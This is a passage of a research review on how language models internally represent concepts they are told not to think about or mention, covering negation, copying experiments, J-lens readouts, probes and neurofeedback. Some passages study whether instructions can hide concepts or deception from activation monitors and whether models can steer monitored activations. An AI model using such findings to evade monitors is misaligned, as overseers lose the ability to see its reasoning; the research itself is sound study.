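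Zhou and colleagues also found that by layer 4, a simple classifier could detect a "not" before "amphibian" almost perfectly from the vector at "amphibian". Around layer 14, attention carried a representation of the alternative to the end of the prompt, so that "not gas" promoted "solid". They found words related to the alternative among the most promoted tokens in over 80% of examples, and words related to the negated concept among the most suppressed in over 30%. One matching word in any of nine layers was enough to count, so both figures are generous, but they suggest that the model builds an alternative more often than it suppresses the original concept.

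Layer 4 is also where the concept-token score peaked in the probing experiments on Llama. The vector at "bear" may well include the prohibition by that layer, but the probe still scores 0.883. Work on translation suggests why. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of six open models on pairs such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They averaged the differences to get a direction for negation, then added or subtracted it while the model translated other sentences.

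In Gemma-3-12B, adding the negation direction negated 99% of English sentences, and subtracting it removed the negation from 95%. Nguyen and colleagues counted a change as successful only if the rest of the sentence's meaning stayed the same. Random directions almost never worked. The English direction also worked on French, Vietnamese and Chinese, though less reliably in some models. In three of the models, a single SAE latent was enough to control negation.

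In these sentences, negation behaves like a separate component that the model adds to the content. If prohibitions work the same way, the model would represent the bear similarly in "white bear" and "do not mention white bear", and a bear probe could score both highly without distinguishing them. This is evidence against the strongest version of the AVOID(bread) idea, in which the model uses an entirely different direction to store a concept it should avoid. The evidence applies only to the tokens where the prompt names the concept.

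Negation does weaken the original content at the end of the prompt. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, they repeated 37–71% of their correct answers to the ordinary questions. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52%. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it originally.

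Yoon and colleagues then examined four open models in cases where the answer did change. At the last token of the prompt, some attention heads took less information from "Spain", which made "Madrid" less likely. Other heads took more from "the capital of", so the model still favored cities. The vectors at "Spain" mattered much less than how strongly the last token attended to them. In one head of Gemma 3 12B, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model avoided the original answer, but only from 38% to 17% when the model repeated it.

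The two accounts differ on what replaces the original. Zhou and colleagues describe a representation built from the negated concept, while Yoon and colleagues find that models tend to promote the same answer in a category, such as "Paris", regardless of which answer they must exclude. The prompts may explain some of the disagreement. "Not an amphibian" includes the concept to reject, but the model has to retrieve "Madrid" itself because the question about Spain never mentions it. A ban on white bears is closer to the amphibian case because it also names the concept.

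A request for the capital of France without the word "Paris" both names the answer and leads the model towards it. Rana used the logit lens on this request and detected the forbidden word only from layer 22 onwards, far later than the probes' early peaks. The results are compatible because the logit lens measured how close the model was to saying "Paris" at the start of its answer, while the probes largely detected a concept in the prompt. All three of these studies of negation and forbidden words look at very short answers, so they don't show what happens when a model has to avoid a concept throughout a longer one, such as a description of a kitchen that can't mention knives.

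## Is the concept active while the model writes about something else?

To find out what remains of the concept once the model has read the prompt and is writing, Lindsey used the copying task that produced the aquarium results. The prompt gives the model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and tells it to write only that sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word. Any trace of that word at the tokens the model writes must have come from the prompt through attention.

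### The results on Claude

Lindsey tested nine models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, on random pairings of 50 words with 50 sentences. In every model, the activations aligned more closely with the word's concept vector when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. The gap usually appeared in the second half of the layers and narrowed towards the final layers. Older and less capable models tended to have a larger gap.

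In most of the models, the word's representation also stayed above baseline under the "don't think" instruction. This result is hard to interpret because every prompt in the experiment contained the word. In the token-by-token plots, the baseline is how closely the same activations align with vectors for unrelated words, such as "elephants". A reading above baseline means that the activations align more closely with the vector for "aquariums" than with those for unrelated words, which might happen after any prompt that mentions aquariums.

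Lindsey also replaced the instruction with an incentive, telling the model "If you think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded", or "punished". In Opus 4.1 these prompts worked almost exactly like "think" and "don't think". The gap was much smaller or absent for statements that affirmed or denied something about the word, such as "I don't often think about aquariums". The same was true of "If *I* think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be punished", which keeps the punishment but is no longer about the model's own thinking. So a negative word near "aquariums" is not enough to produce the effect.

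The models differed most in their final layers. In Opus 4.1 and other recent models, the concept faded to baseline by the last layer, even when the prompt said to "think about" it, but it stayed above baseline in the Claude 3 models. The last layer's vector determines the next word, so Lindsey calls the recent pattern "silent" and likens the older one to a "motor impulse", as if the model were close to saying the word. The silent pattern is direct evidence that a concept can be strong in a model's middle layers yet have practically no influence on what it writes.

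### Adding a prompt without the concept

A replication on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B added the no-mention baseline that the Claude experiment lacked. The researcher paired each of the 50 concepts with each of the 50 sentences, giving 2,500 pairs for each of the two instructions.

Gemma miscopied 4 of the 2,500 sentences under "don't think" and 712 under "think", mostly because it worked the concept into the sentence. The researcher dropped every pair with a miscopied sentence, which left 1,784 pairs. "Think" probably had its strongest effect in the dropped pairs, so the results may understate that effect.

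In the remaining pairs, "think" raised the cosine at nearly every token. The rise began around layer 30 of 62 and levelled off above layer 40. "Don't think" also raised the cosine slightly above the no-mention baseline, but by at most about a tenth as much as "think" did.

The researcher then used an NLA to describe the activations at each token, for 8 of the concepts and 16 of the sentences. The descriptions often evoked a concept without naming it, such as by mentioning a crimson stain when the concept was blood, so another language model, GPT-4.1, rated how clearly each description referred to the concept, from 0 to 100.

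| Instruction | Average score over all tokens | Average of each sentence's highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Think about the concept | 54.4 | 91.4 |
| Don't think about the concept | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| No mention of the concept | 0.04 | 0.2 |

Average token scores under "don't think" were very close to those with no mention of the concept. The highest scores showed slightly more of the concept, because what remained under "don't think" was mostly isolated spikes at single tokens, which almost disappear in an average over a whole sentence. The SAE results were broadly similar. Latents fired under "think" and almost never under "don't think", although the researcher had checked only a few of them by hand.

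The three conditions rank in the same order by cosine and by NLA, but the apparent size of the effect differs greatly. "Think" produced only a small shift in cosine, well within the spread of readings for unrelated words, while the NLA readings separated the conditions almost completely. The researcher concluded that the effect is large and that the concept vector is a crude way to measure it.

Gemma seems to retain less of a forbidden concept than Claude does. Different baselines may explain part of this gap. But Anthropic's J-lens experiments on Claude included a baseline that didn't mention the concept, and still found a clear trace of it under "do not think about" instructions, so the models probably differ too.

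### Suppression in other open models

Another replication covered 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. It used unrelated concepts as its baseline, as Lindsey had. All 14 models represented the concept above baseline when told to think about it. When they were told not to, the readings were near baseline and often slightly positive.

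Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, give the full results of the 25-model benchmark, which spans seven families and 4 to 744 billion parameters. They used ten concepts and 50 sentences and compared each instruction with a no-mention baseline. Their measure of an instruction's effect is

d′ = (M₁ − M₀) / SD₀

where M₁ is the average projection onto the concept vector with the instruction, M₀ is the average without it, and SD₀ is how much the projection varies from sentence to sentence without it. A d′ of 2 means that the instruction raised the concept by twice the ordinary variation between sentences. Each model's score is the average over the ten concepts at the layer where the instruction worked best. For "do not think about", the researchers reversed the sign, so a positive score means that the concept fell *below*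 its no-mention level.

| Model | Rise under "think about" | Fall below no mention under "do not think about" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 12.93 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3-Coder 480B | 10.93 | −0.35 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.83 | 0.15 |

Gemma 4 31B was the only model in which the concept's representation fell clearly below its no-mention level. The other 24 scored between −0.35 and 0.56, so suppression in these models only returns the concept to baseline. There is little reason to expect a further drop, since a model hardly represents bread while writing an unrelated sentence about a crowded bus.

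Even saying that the concept returns to its no-mention baseline somewhat overstates the result, because each model's score comes from its best layer. A model can score near zero while the concept stays above baseline in other layers, and picking the best layer makes small positive scores likely by chance. Six models scored below zero, which means that on average the concept stayed above baseline at every layer the researchers measured.

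The result also depends on whether the concept is measured by projection or cosine. Kowalski and colleagues found that in the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, the cosine stayed above baseline under "do not think about", but the projection fell back close to baseline because the activations became shorter. Shortening an activation shrinks its projection onto every direction, so the part of the fall due to shortening is not specific to the forbidden concept.

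Neither the benchmark nor the Gemma replication includes a baseline in which the prompt only mentions the concept, so the prohibition might contribute little to the low readings under "do not think about". Readings for "bread" may also be low when the prompt merely mentions the word and the model copies a sentence about a bus.

### Which tokens carry the concept

The concept is more active at some words of the copied sentence than at others. In Claude, Lindsey saw spikes at particular tokens but no obvious pattern in where they fell. In Gemma 3 27B, the concept was strongest at words such as "the", "of" and "in". The researcher noticed that the concept could come next at these points. For example, "blood" could follow "They watched the" but could hardly follow "They watched the sunset".

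Kowalski and colleagues sorted tokens by part of speech in 20 models and found the strongest effects at punctuation and at determiners, such as "the" and "a". They suggest that models have spare capacity at these tokens. A model has to encode much less to copy a comma than to copy a word like "crowded", which leaves more capacity to represent the concept of bread.

Determiners fit both explanations, while prepositions are easier to explain by what could come next and commas by spare capacity. If the readings peak where the concept could come next, the concept vector may partly measure the model's readiness to say "bread" rather than a background thought about it.

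The little activation of the concept that remained under "do not think about" was also strongest at punctuation and determiners. A researcher who measures only at nouns and verbs, or averages over all tokens, could easily miss it.

### Marked text or deliberate control?

Lindsey proposes that some attention heads draw on earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately, so they carry a little information about "aquariums" to every later position whatever the instruction is. This would explain why the concept stays slightly active under "don't think". It is a simpler mechanism than models controlling their thoughts, an idea that the copying results have encouraged.

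The instruction would then adjust how much information the heads carry. Each position supplies a vector called a key, and a head takes more information from positions whose keys match its query. If the model adds a component meaning roughly "worth attending to" to certain keys, heads will draw more on the text at those positions, and the opposite component will make them draw less on it. Lindsey suspects that models learned to do this because users often ask them to talk about a topic or to leave one out, and that an instruction to "think about" something uses the same mechanism.

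In the incentive prompt "If you think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be punished", the threat comes after the word "aquariums", so it cannot affect the vector at that word. The mark that distinguishes "punished" from "rewarded" must therefore be on later tokens, possibly those of the copied sentence, as Lindsey suggests.

Very small models provide some of the best evidence for a simple mechanism. In the 14-model replication, even Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters represented the concept more strongly under "think" than under "don't think", and the gap showed no clear trend with model size. The replicators considered it unlikely that models this small monitor and regulate their own states, and they favoured the attention explanation. These results show that the basic effect doesn't require a more sophisticated ability, though large models could still have one.

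The benchmark results support the same conclusion. The smallest Llama model tested got the highest overall score for control, and in most families newer models scored lower than older ones. Kowalski and colleagues also tested published checkpoints from throughout the training of two Olmo models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' overall scores were between 0.09 and 0.23 early in pre-training, about 0.38 at the end of pre-training, and 0.40 and 0.42 after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Most of the ability therefore came from learning to predict text.

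Other results look more like deliberate control. When the prompt asked for an intensity from 1 to 4, most models generally activated the concept more strongly for higher numbers. They could also concentrate the activation in part of the sentence, most reliably at the end. But no model could confine it to a layer named in the prompt, and hardly any could confine it to punctuation or adjectives when told to.

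These successes and failures fit a mechanism learned from ordinary writing, where people ask writers to stress a topic more or leave it until the end, but have no reason to ask for it only in layer 20. The model could produce the successes by marking how strongly the topic applies to the text, without access to its own activations.

None of these experiments blocked or altered those attention heads, so the mechanism is still a hypothesis. Yoon and colleagues studied negated questions and found heads that took less information from "Spain" when the question ruled out Madrid, which makes the hypothesis more plausible.

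Lindsey's explanation of the silent pattern has less support. Lindsey proposes that a capable model becomes so confident of the next word that this prediction drowns out everything else in the final layers. The 14-model replication found that confidence usually formed before the concept faded, but the timing of the two was at best weakly related.

### Learning control from a score

A stricter test of deliberate control would leave the concept out of the prompt, so that the model had no word to attend to. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) does this by borrowing neurofeedback from neuroscience, a method in which people watch a signal computed from their own brain activity and learn to change it.

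Ji-An and colleagues chose a direction in a model's activations, such as one that separates moral from immoral sentences. They showed the model up to 256 sentences, each labelled 0 or 1 according to the model's activations along that direction, and then told it to imitate one of the labels. The model's activations shifted toward that label when it wrote its own sentence, and the shift grew with the number of examples. They also shifted toward the label when the researchers supplied the sentence, but much less.

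Lindsey objects that the examples reveal what kind of sentence the model should write. After seeing many sentences about kind acts labelled 1, a model told to imitate label 1 will prepare to write about a kind act. Its activations may reflect that plan even when the researchers replace its answer with another sentence. Lindsey concedes that the copying task has a similar weakness, which the instruction to write nothing else reduces but does not remove. Telling the model "Think about aquariums" may only make it partly prepare to mention them.

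*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed the labelled examples to meet this objection. Four models repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns and saw only a score after each turn, with no explanation of what it measured. Rewarding opposite qualities, such as positive and negative sentiment, produced a significant difference in the expected direction in 45 of 120 tests. The effects were small and inconsistent, and half the tests measured the model's ratings of the sentence rather than its activations.

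In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) separated planning from control more directly by having models write sentences to raise or lower a score computed from their own or another model's activations. Gemma 4 31B moved its own score by 24 points, on a scale where 100 points cover nearly the full range of scores for ordinary sentences. But it moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so it had probably learned which sentences scored well without special access to its own activations.

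With a fixed sentence, seven of the ten models that Baldelli and colleagues tested showed no control. In the other three, the scores under "maximise" and "minimise" differed by 0.4 to 1.8 points, a real but tiny effect. Models shift their activations a great deal when the prompt names a concept but hardly at all when they get only a score, as one would expect if the main mechanism is attention to a named word. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because a model that gets only a score also has to discover what to change.

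### Copying never calls for the concept

The main limitation of all these experiments is that the forbidden concept is useless for the task. The prompt supplies every word of the sentence about the bus, and thinking of bread would not help the model write any of them. If the model had to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives, there would be several points where knives were a natural thing to mention and it had to write something else. A concept may fade easily when the task gives the model no reason to use it, but not when the task keeps evoking it.

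Making the task harder doesn't remove this limitation. Kowalski and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B factorise polynomials while thinking about an unrelated concept. The concept stayed above baseline at most levels of difficulty, even as accuracy fell from 96% to 11%, and thinking about it did not make the answers worse. But the task was again unrelated to the concept, and the experiment had no "do not think about" condition.

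Whether instructions can hide a concept from activation monitors seems to depend on what the model is doing. The monitors mostly missed suppressed concepts during copying, but instructions did not hide deception from a probe while two Qwen3 models were actually deceiving.

The four sentences that Gemma miscopied under "don't think" come closest to the kitchen case, because the text of each one involved the forbidden concept. Told not to think about snow, the model changed "covered with snow" to "covered with white". Told not to think about bread, it changed "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" to "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment." To reword the bread sentence this way, the model presumably had to represent what it was avoiding. The researcher excluded these sentences from the analysis, so there is no measurement of how active the concept of bread was while Gemma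 avoided it.

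## Does it matter how the prohibition is worded?

Nearly all the copying experiments used the same wording, "do not think about X". People who write prompts for real software phrase their prohibitions in many ways. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts collected from program code, found at least one negative instruction in roughly 31% of them.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared several wordings in *Verbalizable Representations*, Anthropic's J-lens study. Forbidding the model to think about a concept had very little effect, while calling the concept irrelevant suppressed it.

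### Forbidden, irrelevant or merely mentioned

The researchers had Claude models copy an unrelated sentence, such as "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", using a prompt that also included an instruction about a target X. They read the J-lens at the copied words and counted a trial if the target ranked first at any layer and position. They wrote five to eight phrasings for each condition that mentioned the target, and also ran a baseline that didn't mention it.

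| Condition | Typical wording | How often the target ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | "Concentrate on X while you write" | Most trials |
| Mention | X appears somewhere, with no instruction | Most trials, slightly fewer than focus |
| Don't think | "Whatever you do, do not think about X" | About as often as mention |
| Ignore | "X is irrelevant to this task" | Far less often than mention, but not never |
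| No mention | – | Almost never |

This pattern holds whether the target is a member of a category or the result of a calculation. The readouts could include words that were not in the prompt. When a model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" was first in the readout, and when one was told to work out 3² − 2, the first word was "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

The pattern did not hold in a third task, in which the model silently counted the characters in each line of a passage. The researchers scored this task differently, by measuring the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the line's true width. On Claude Opus 4.5, this share ranged from 14% to 56% across phrasings of the focus instruction alone. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the task is harder both to perform and to specify, since some phrasings asked for a character count and others for a "column number".

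In the first two tasks, telling the model not to think about the concept left its internal representation in place but did not strengthen it. The drop under the "irrelevant" wording is stronger evidence of suppression than the low readings from experiments that had no baseline prompt merely mentioning the concept.

Lindsey's hypothesis about attention suggests one reason why calling a concept irrelevant works better than banning it. If attention heads take more from text that the model has marked as worth attending to, then "irrelevant" should lead the model to mark the concept as not worth attending to, while "whatever you do" makes the concept sound important. But the word order doesn't fit this explanation well. In "X is irrelevant to this task", the vector at X cannot reflect the word "irrelevant", which comes later, so any mark has to be on later tokens. In "do not think about X", the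 prohibition comes first, so the model could mark X directly, yet this wording suppresses the concept less.

The "irrelevant" wording also had the advantage of being true, since citrus fruits have nothing to do with a crooked painting. But a model asked to describe a kitchen may not treat knives as irrelevant just because it is told they are.

### Words of failure

Gurnee and colleagues also examined which other words appear in the readout when a prompt forbids a thought. They tested 40 concepts (30 famous names and 10 common nouns) on a finished Claude model and on its base model, which had learned to predict text but had not gone through post-training, the stage that produces an assistant. They counted a word if it ranked in the top five at any copied token in any layer from 38 to 92.

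Suppression failed almost completely by this measure. The concept appeared in the readout in nearly every trial, whether the instruction was to think about it or not to think about it, although both models copied the sentence perfectly each time. When the forbidden concept was the Golden Gate Bridge, the base model's readout contained "Golden", and the finished model's contained "bridge" and "damn".

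Under "don't think", words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of the finished model's trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% for the base model. Under "think about X", neither appeared in either model. The generous top-five rule can't explain the contrast, because it applied to every condition.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this is a trace of metacognition, the model's assessment of its own thinking. They call the reading speculative because they did not show that the failure to suppress the concept produces the words. The instruction alone might produce them. Anthropic's public summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), is less tentative and describes Claude as seeming to notice when its control fails. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues consider the study's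 signs of self-monitoring preliminary but find it striking that post-training seems to add them.

The caution is justified because the concept surfaced in nearly every trial, leaving few successes to compare with the failures. If "damn" marks a failure to suppress the concept, it should appear less often when the concept stays out of the readout. A wording that suppresses the concept more effectively would provide more trials of that kind.

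"Damn" could also appear because it belongs to the model's expected reply, whether or not the model failed to suppress the concept. The J-lens lists words that the model is disposed to say, and people told not to think of an elephant tend to reply that they just did. Elsewhere in the study, the finished model represented parts of its likely reply early. When a user mentioned a bereavement, words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked high while the model was still reading the message, and higher than in the base model.

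### Imagining something that isn't so

An instruction that changes the J-lens readout may still leave most of the model's representation unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in the experiment that the earlier JavaScript example comes from. They told Claude to imagine that JavaScript snippets were Python, that present-tense sentences were in the past tense, that nouns were verbs, and that lowercase words were in capitals, with 24 examples of each. For comparison, they also showed Claude texts that really had those properties.

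One measurement at the tokens of the text was how strongly the J-lens showed the property's name, such as "python". The other was the reading of a linear probe for the property, with the part of the probe that lies in the J-space removed. The instruction typically raised the J-lens reading for the name by several standard deviations but left the probe reading within about one standard deviation of its baseline in all four categories. Real examples moved the probe reading by three to six standard deviations. Claude apparently represented Python in the J-space while continuing to process the code as JavaScript.

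If prohibitions work the same way, an instruction could remove "knife" from the J-lens readout and leave the rest of the knife representation unchanged. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it tested raising a property, not lowering one, and the property belonged to a text that the model was reading. A model has to track which language code is written in to read it, but it doesn't need to represent citrus fruits to process a sentence about a painting.

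The parallel is closer when the task evokes the forbidden concept, such as describing a kitchen while avoiding knives. Ordinary processing might still represent knives, with the instruction affecting only the small part available for report and deliberate reasoning. That would still be a real change, because that part has the most influence on what the model reports.

### Why other readings found so little

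The table compares the results for "do not think about X". Gurnee and colleagues found that a forbidden concept surfaced in Claude about as often as a mentioned one, while Kowalski and colleagues found that most instruments hardly detected the forbidden concept in open models.

| Instrument | Models | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens | Claude, several sizes | Target ranks first at any layer and position | About the bare-mention rate |
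| J-lens | One Claude model and its base | Concept in the top five at any copied token, layers 38–92 | Nearly every trial |
| J-lens | 13 open models | Concept in the top ten, at its most responsive layer | Under 10% of trials in 11 models |
| Linear probes | 9 open models | Score above a threshold set for 1% false alarms | 5–21% of trials |
| NLA | Gemma 3 27B | Description names the concept | 0 of 500 trials |
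| Concept vectors | 25 open models | Average projection over the copied tokens | Near the no-mention level in 24 models |

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Suppose that a copied sentence has 12 tokens and that researchers read 40 layers, which gives a concept 480 chances to rank first. If it does so with a probability of 0.2% each time, and the chances are independent, it will rank first somewhere in

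1 − 0.998⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 62%

of trials. With a probability of 2%, it will do so in practically all of them. A tenfold difference in how often the concept surfaces has become the difference between 62% and 100%. An average over the same 480 readings would preserve the tenfold difference, but both averages would look tiny. Neighbouring layers give similar readouts, so real chances are not independent and the exact figures would differ, but the distortion goes in the same direction.

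Counting a hit anywhere therefore detects faint traces well but doesn't reliably show how strong ones differ. This may be one reason focusing, mentioning and forbidding gave such similar results on Claude. False alarms don't explain the similarity, because the same rule produced almost no hits when the prompt never brought up the concept.

The NLA scores from the Gemma replication show the same effect in real data. The score under "think" was 45 times as high as under "don't think" when averaged over all tokens, but only nine times as high when calculated from each sentence's highest score.

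Concept vectors may also be insensitive to the kind of change that an instruction makes. Split a concept vector v into its J-space part j and a remainder at right angles to it. On Claude, j typically accounts for 6–7% of the squared length of v. If an instruction adds j alone to an activation, the projection onto v rises by

(j · v) / |v| = |j|² / |v| ≈ 0.065 |v|

Adding all of v would raise it by |v|, about fifteen times as much. If instructions act mainly on the J-space, as the imagining experiment suggests, a concept vector captures only a small part of the effect, and ordinary differences between sentences could easily hide a weak trace.

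None of this explains the J-lens results on open models. Kowalski and colleagues accepted any rank in the top ten, though at only one layer per concept. Under "think about", their lens found the concept in 76–99% of trials in nine of the thirteen models, but under "do not think about" it mostly missed it. The results therefore probably differ because Claude differs from these models, or because the two studies used different kinds of concepts. Kowalski and colleagues used plain nouns such as "bread" and "denim".

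The results from the open models don't rule out a weak trace of the forbidden concept. The J-lens found the concept more often in GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen 3.5 9B, the two models where it also worked best under "think about", so a better lens might find more in the others. Probes calibrated to flag 1% of no-mention trials flagged 5–21% of the trials with a prohibition. The NLA's rate of zero is weaker evidence against a trace than it seems, because the NLA named the concept in only 32% of trials even when the prompt told Gemma to think about it.

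The two sets of results may disagree only about how long a mentioned word stays active, not about what a prohibition does. That would be the case if open models retain as little after a bare mention as after a prohibition, which Kowalski and colleagues did not test.

Wording is the remaining possible explanation. Kowalski and colleagues used a plain "Do not think about X while you write", without the emphatic "whatever you do". The 14-model replication tried three of the Claude wordings on open models: "Concentrate on X while you write", "X is irrelevant to this task" and "Whatever you do, do not think about X". Measured with concept vectors, these gave no more control than plain "think" and "don't think". The advantage of "irrelevant" might therefore exist only in the J-space, or only in Claude. There may also have been little room for improvement, since the readings under plain "don't think"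 were already close to baseline. Applying the J-lens to an open model under the "irrelevant" wording would help to decide between these explanations, but neither open-model study did so.

### Does wording change what the model writes?

If a ban keeps a concept active, a positive instruction might be easier to obey than a negative one. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a requirement on the number of words in an answer, which a program can check exactly. They worded the same requirement in several ways and gave each version to the models three times for each of 100 short tasks. The table shows how often nine models complied with four of the versions.

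| Wording | Compliance |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 54.9% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" | 36.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 33.8% |

The word "avoid" may not explain the large gap between the top and bottom rows. The third version contains no negative word and does nearly as badly, apparently because the number comes late in a longer sentence. Other negative versions did well. In a larger comparison of eleven models, "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" reached 50.1%, against 49.5% for the plain positive instruction. These results therefore give little support to the general advice to avoid negative instructions. The finding may not carry over to forbidden concepts, though, because a word count has no related concepts for the prompt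 to evoke.

Another suggestion is to avoid naming what you forbid. In Rana's experiments with forbidden answers, the ban raised the probability of the forbidden word in 27% of the prompts where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went on to disobey, and in 13% of those where it complied. Across both groups, this happened in about one prompt in six. Part of the difference between the groups follows from how they are defined, since the model is unlikely to disobey unless the forbidden word is probable. Rana suggests banning a whole category ("Do not mention any cities") or phrasing the request positively ("Use only general geographic terms"), but did not test either.

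Ramnauth and Scassellati compared prohibitions that named a concept with ones that only described it, and found no advantage in leaving out the name. Models used the concept's names in 10.0% of answers when the prompt didn't refer to the concept, and never under either prohibition. Both prohibitions also left the answers slightly closer in meaning to the concept than without a prohibition. The shift was small, 0.012 on their similarity measure in each case, and the confidence interval for the prohibition that only described the concept barely excluded zero. Their description still evoked the white bear, so a ban on all animals, or a request to describe only the ice, would better test Rana's suggestion.

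Giving the model something else to do may matter more than either choice. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) examined models playing a simulated user with a particular attitude to risk. The persona also shifted their answers to questions unrelated to risk, and the researchers tried several instructions to contain this shift. It was large enough to measure in 31 combinations of model, task and persona. A bare prohibition contained it in few of them, while an instruction that limited where the persona applied and supplied a default for everything else contained it in most. When the model had to choose between two options, the second instruction worked in only three of five combinations.

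Labelling each question as not a risk decision also did little to contain the persona's influence, although this label is close to the "irrelevant" wording that worked best in the J-lens experiments. The persona may be harder to set aside than a word in the prompt because the model still has to play it. The instruction that did work has a drawback too, because the default it sets shifts the answers in its own direction.

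## Does the model need the concept in order to avoid it?

If a model had to keep a concept active to avoid it, no rewording of the prohibition could remove the concept altogether. Both papers named after Wegner's white bear start from this idea. Ramnauth and Scassellati write that to suppress a concept, "the model must first represent it", and *Don't Think of the White Bear* uses the same premise to explain why a prohibition might backfire. The idea combines several claims, one of which can be false.

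### The argument step by step

A model that describes a kitchen without mentioning knives must represent knives at some point. It has to treat text about knives differently from text about spoons, which requires some internal state that differs when the text is about knives. That state is a representation of knives in a minimal sense.

Ramnauth and Scassellati also suggest that the model has to maintain the representation throughout its answer. Any token could break the rule, so the model may have to keep checking its next words against the forbidden concept. They relate this to the frame problem in AI, the difficulty of working out which of the many things one knows matter for the next action.

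But the model might need to represent knives only while it reads the instruction. It could then carry forward only a lower probability for words such as "knife" and "blade", and so avoid knives without representing them at any token of the answer.

Avoiding a *word* doesn't require the concept. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models play Taboo, a game in which players describe a target word without using the forbidden words on a card, with 194 Italian cards. In one version, a program that used only spelling, not meaning, set the probability of every token that matched the stem of a forbidden word to zero. Gemma 3 4B followed the rules in 98.5% of its descriptions with this program, compared with 91.2% when a prompt listed the forbidden words and 34.0% with no restriction.

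For the same reason, it could not enforce a ban on a concept. It sometimes blocked harmless words that shared a root with a forbidden one, and it would have let through "what you chop onions with", which contains no forbidden word. Catching that phrase requires recognising what it means, so the argument that avoidance requires a representation is stronger for forbidden concepts than for forbidden words.

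The Taboo results also hint that an instruction does more than lower the probability of the listed words. Candussio and colleagues tried a second program that let the model write freely but made it back up whenever it completed a forbidden word. When Gemma guessed the targets from the descriptions, the right word was among its ten most likely guesses for 17.0% of the descriptions written under this program and 11.3% of those written under the prompt. The researchers suggest that a model following the instruction becomes too cautious and says less. With 194 cards, the difference is about eleven descriptions, so this is weak evidence.

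### Avoiding an answer by not retrieving it

A model can also avoid an answer without fully working it out. Yoon and colleagues found this in Gemma 3 12B with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" The negation moved the vector at the prompt's last token in much the same direction whatever the answer was. At layer 22, the individual changes had a mean cosine similarity of 0.85 with the average change. Subtracting the average change from the vector brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. An average over many different questions can't specify Madrid, so this signal amounts to something like "give a different answer", without identifying which answer to avoid.

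In later layers, the model retrieves less of the original answer and promotes its default answer from the same category. This works badly when the default is the answer it should avoid. Gemma changed its answer in 53.2% of cases when the default and original answers differed, but in only 34.2% when they were the same. The model also does worse when it is more confident in the original answer, whereas it would be expected to do better if it used its knowledge of that answer to exclude it.

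Yoon and colleagues then strengthened parts of this mechanism in cases where the model had wrongly repeated itself. Suppressing the original by blocking what the relevant heads took from "Spain" changed only about 5% of the answers, while supplying a substitute by doubling the push towards the favourites changed about 41%.

Zhou and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B builds an alternative, such as "solid" for "not gas". The model needs "gas" to build the alternative, but may need only "solid" afterward. Accuracy dropped sharply when they stopped the last token from drawing on the rest of the prompt around layer 14, where the alternative reaches that token.

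### Naming France and avoiding it

In Claude, by contrast, removing a concept can make the model worse at avoiding it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment that tested whether the J-space matters more for avoiding a concept than for naming it. The experiment was modelled on a test from psychology, in which people can give a primed response without being aware of the prime but seem to need that awareness to deliberately give a different one.

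Researchers wrote sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked Claude either to name the country the sentence described or to "name a country that the sentence is NOT describing". They kept the 63 items on which Claude gave the implied concept a probability of at least 85% when asked to name it and at most 15% when asked to avoid it.

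Next, they removed the concept's J-lens vector v from the activations. Removing a direction means subtracting the part of the activation h that lies along it:

h′ = h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v

If h is (12, 4, 3) and v is (0, 3, 4), then h′ is (12, 1.12, −0.84). The dot product of h′ and v is zero, and the part of h perpendicular to v is unchanged. The effect on Claude depended on which layers the researchers changed this way.

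| Where they removed the "France" vector | Asked to name the country | Asked to name a different one |
|---|---|---|
| Early (38–54% of the way through the model) | Names France about as reliably as before | Says France about five times as often |
| Late (75–92%) | Says France less often | Says France even less often than before |

The late result makes sense if the vector in those layers represents an intention to say "France". Without it, the model is less likely to say the word, whichever question it is answering. The early result matters more for the argument because it suggests that Claude uses its early representation of France to identify the country to leave out.

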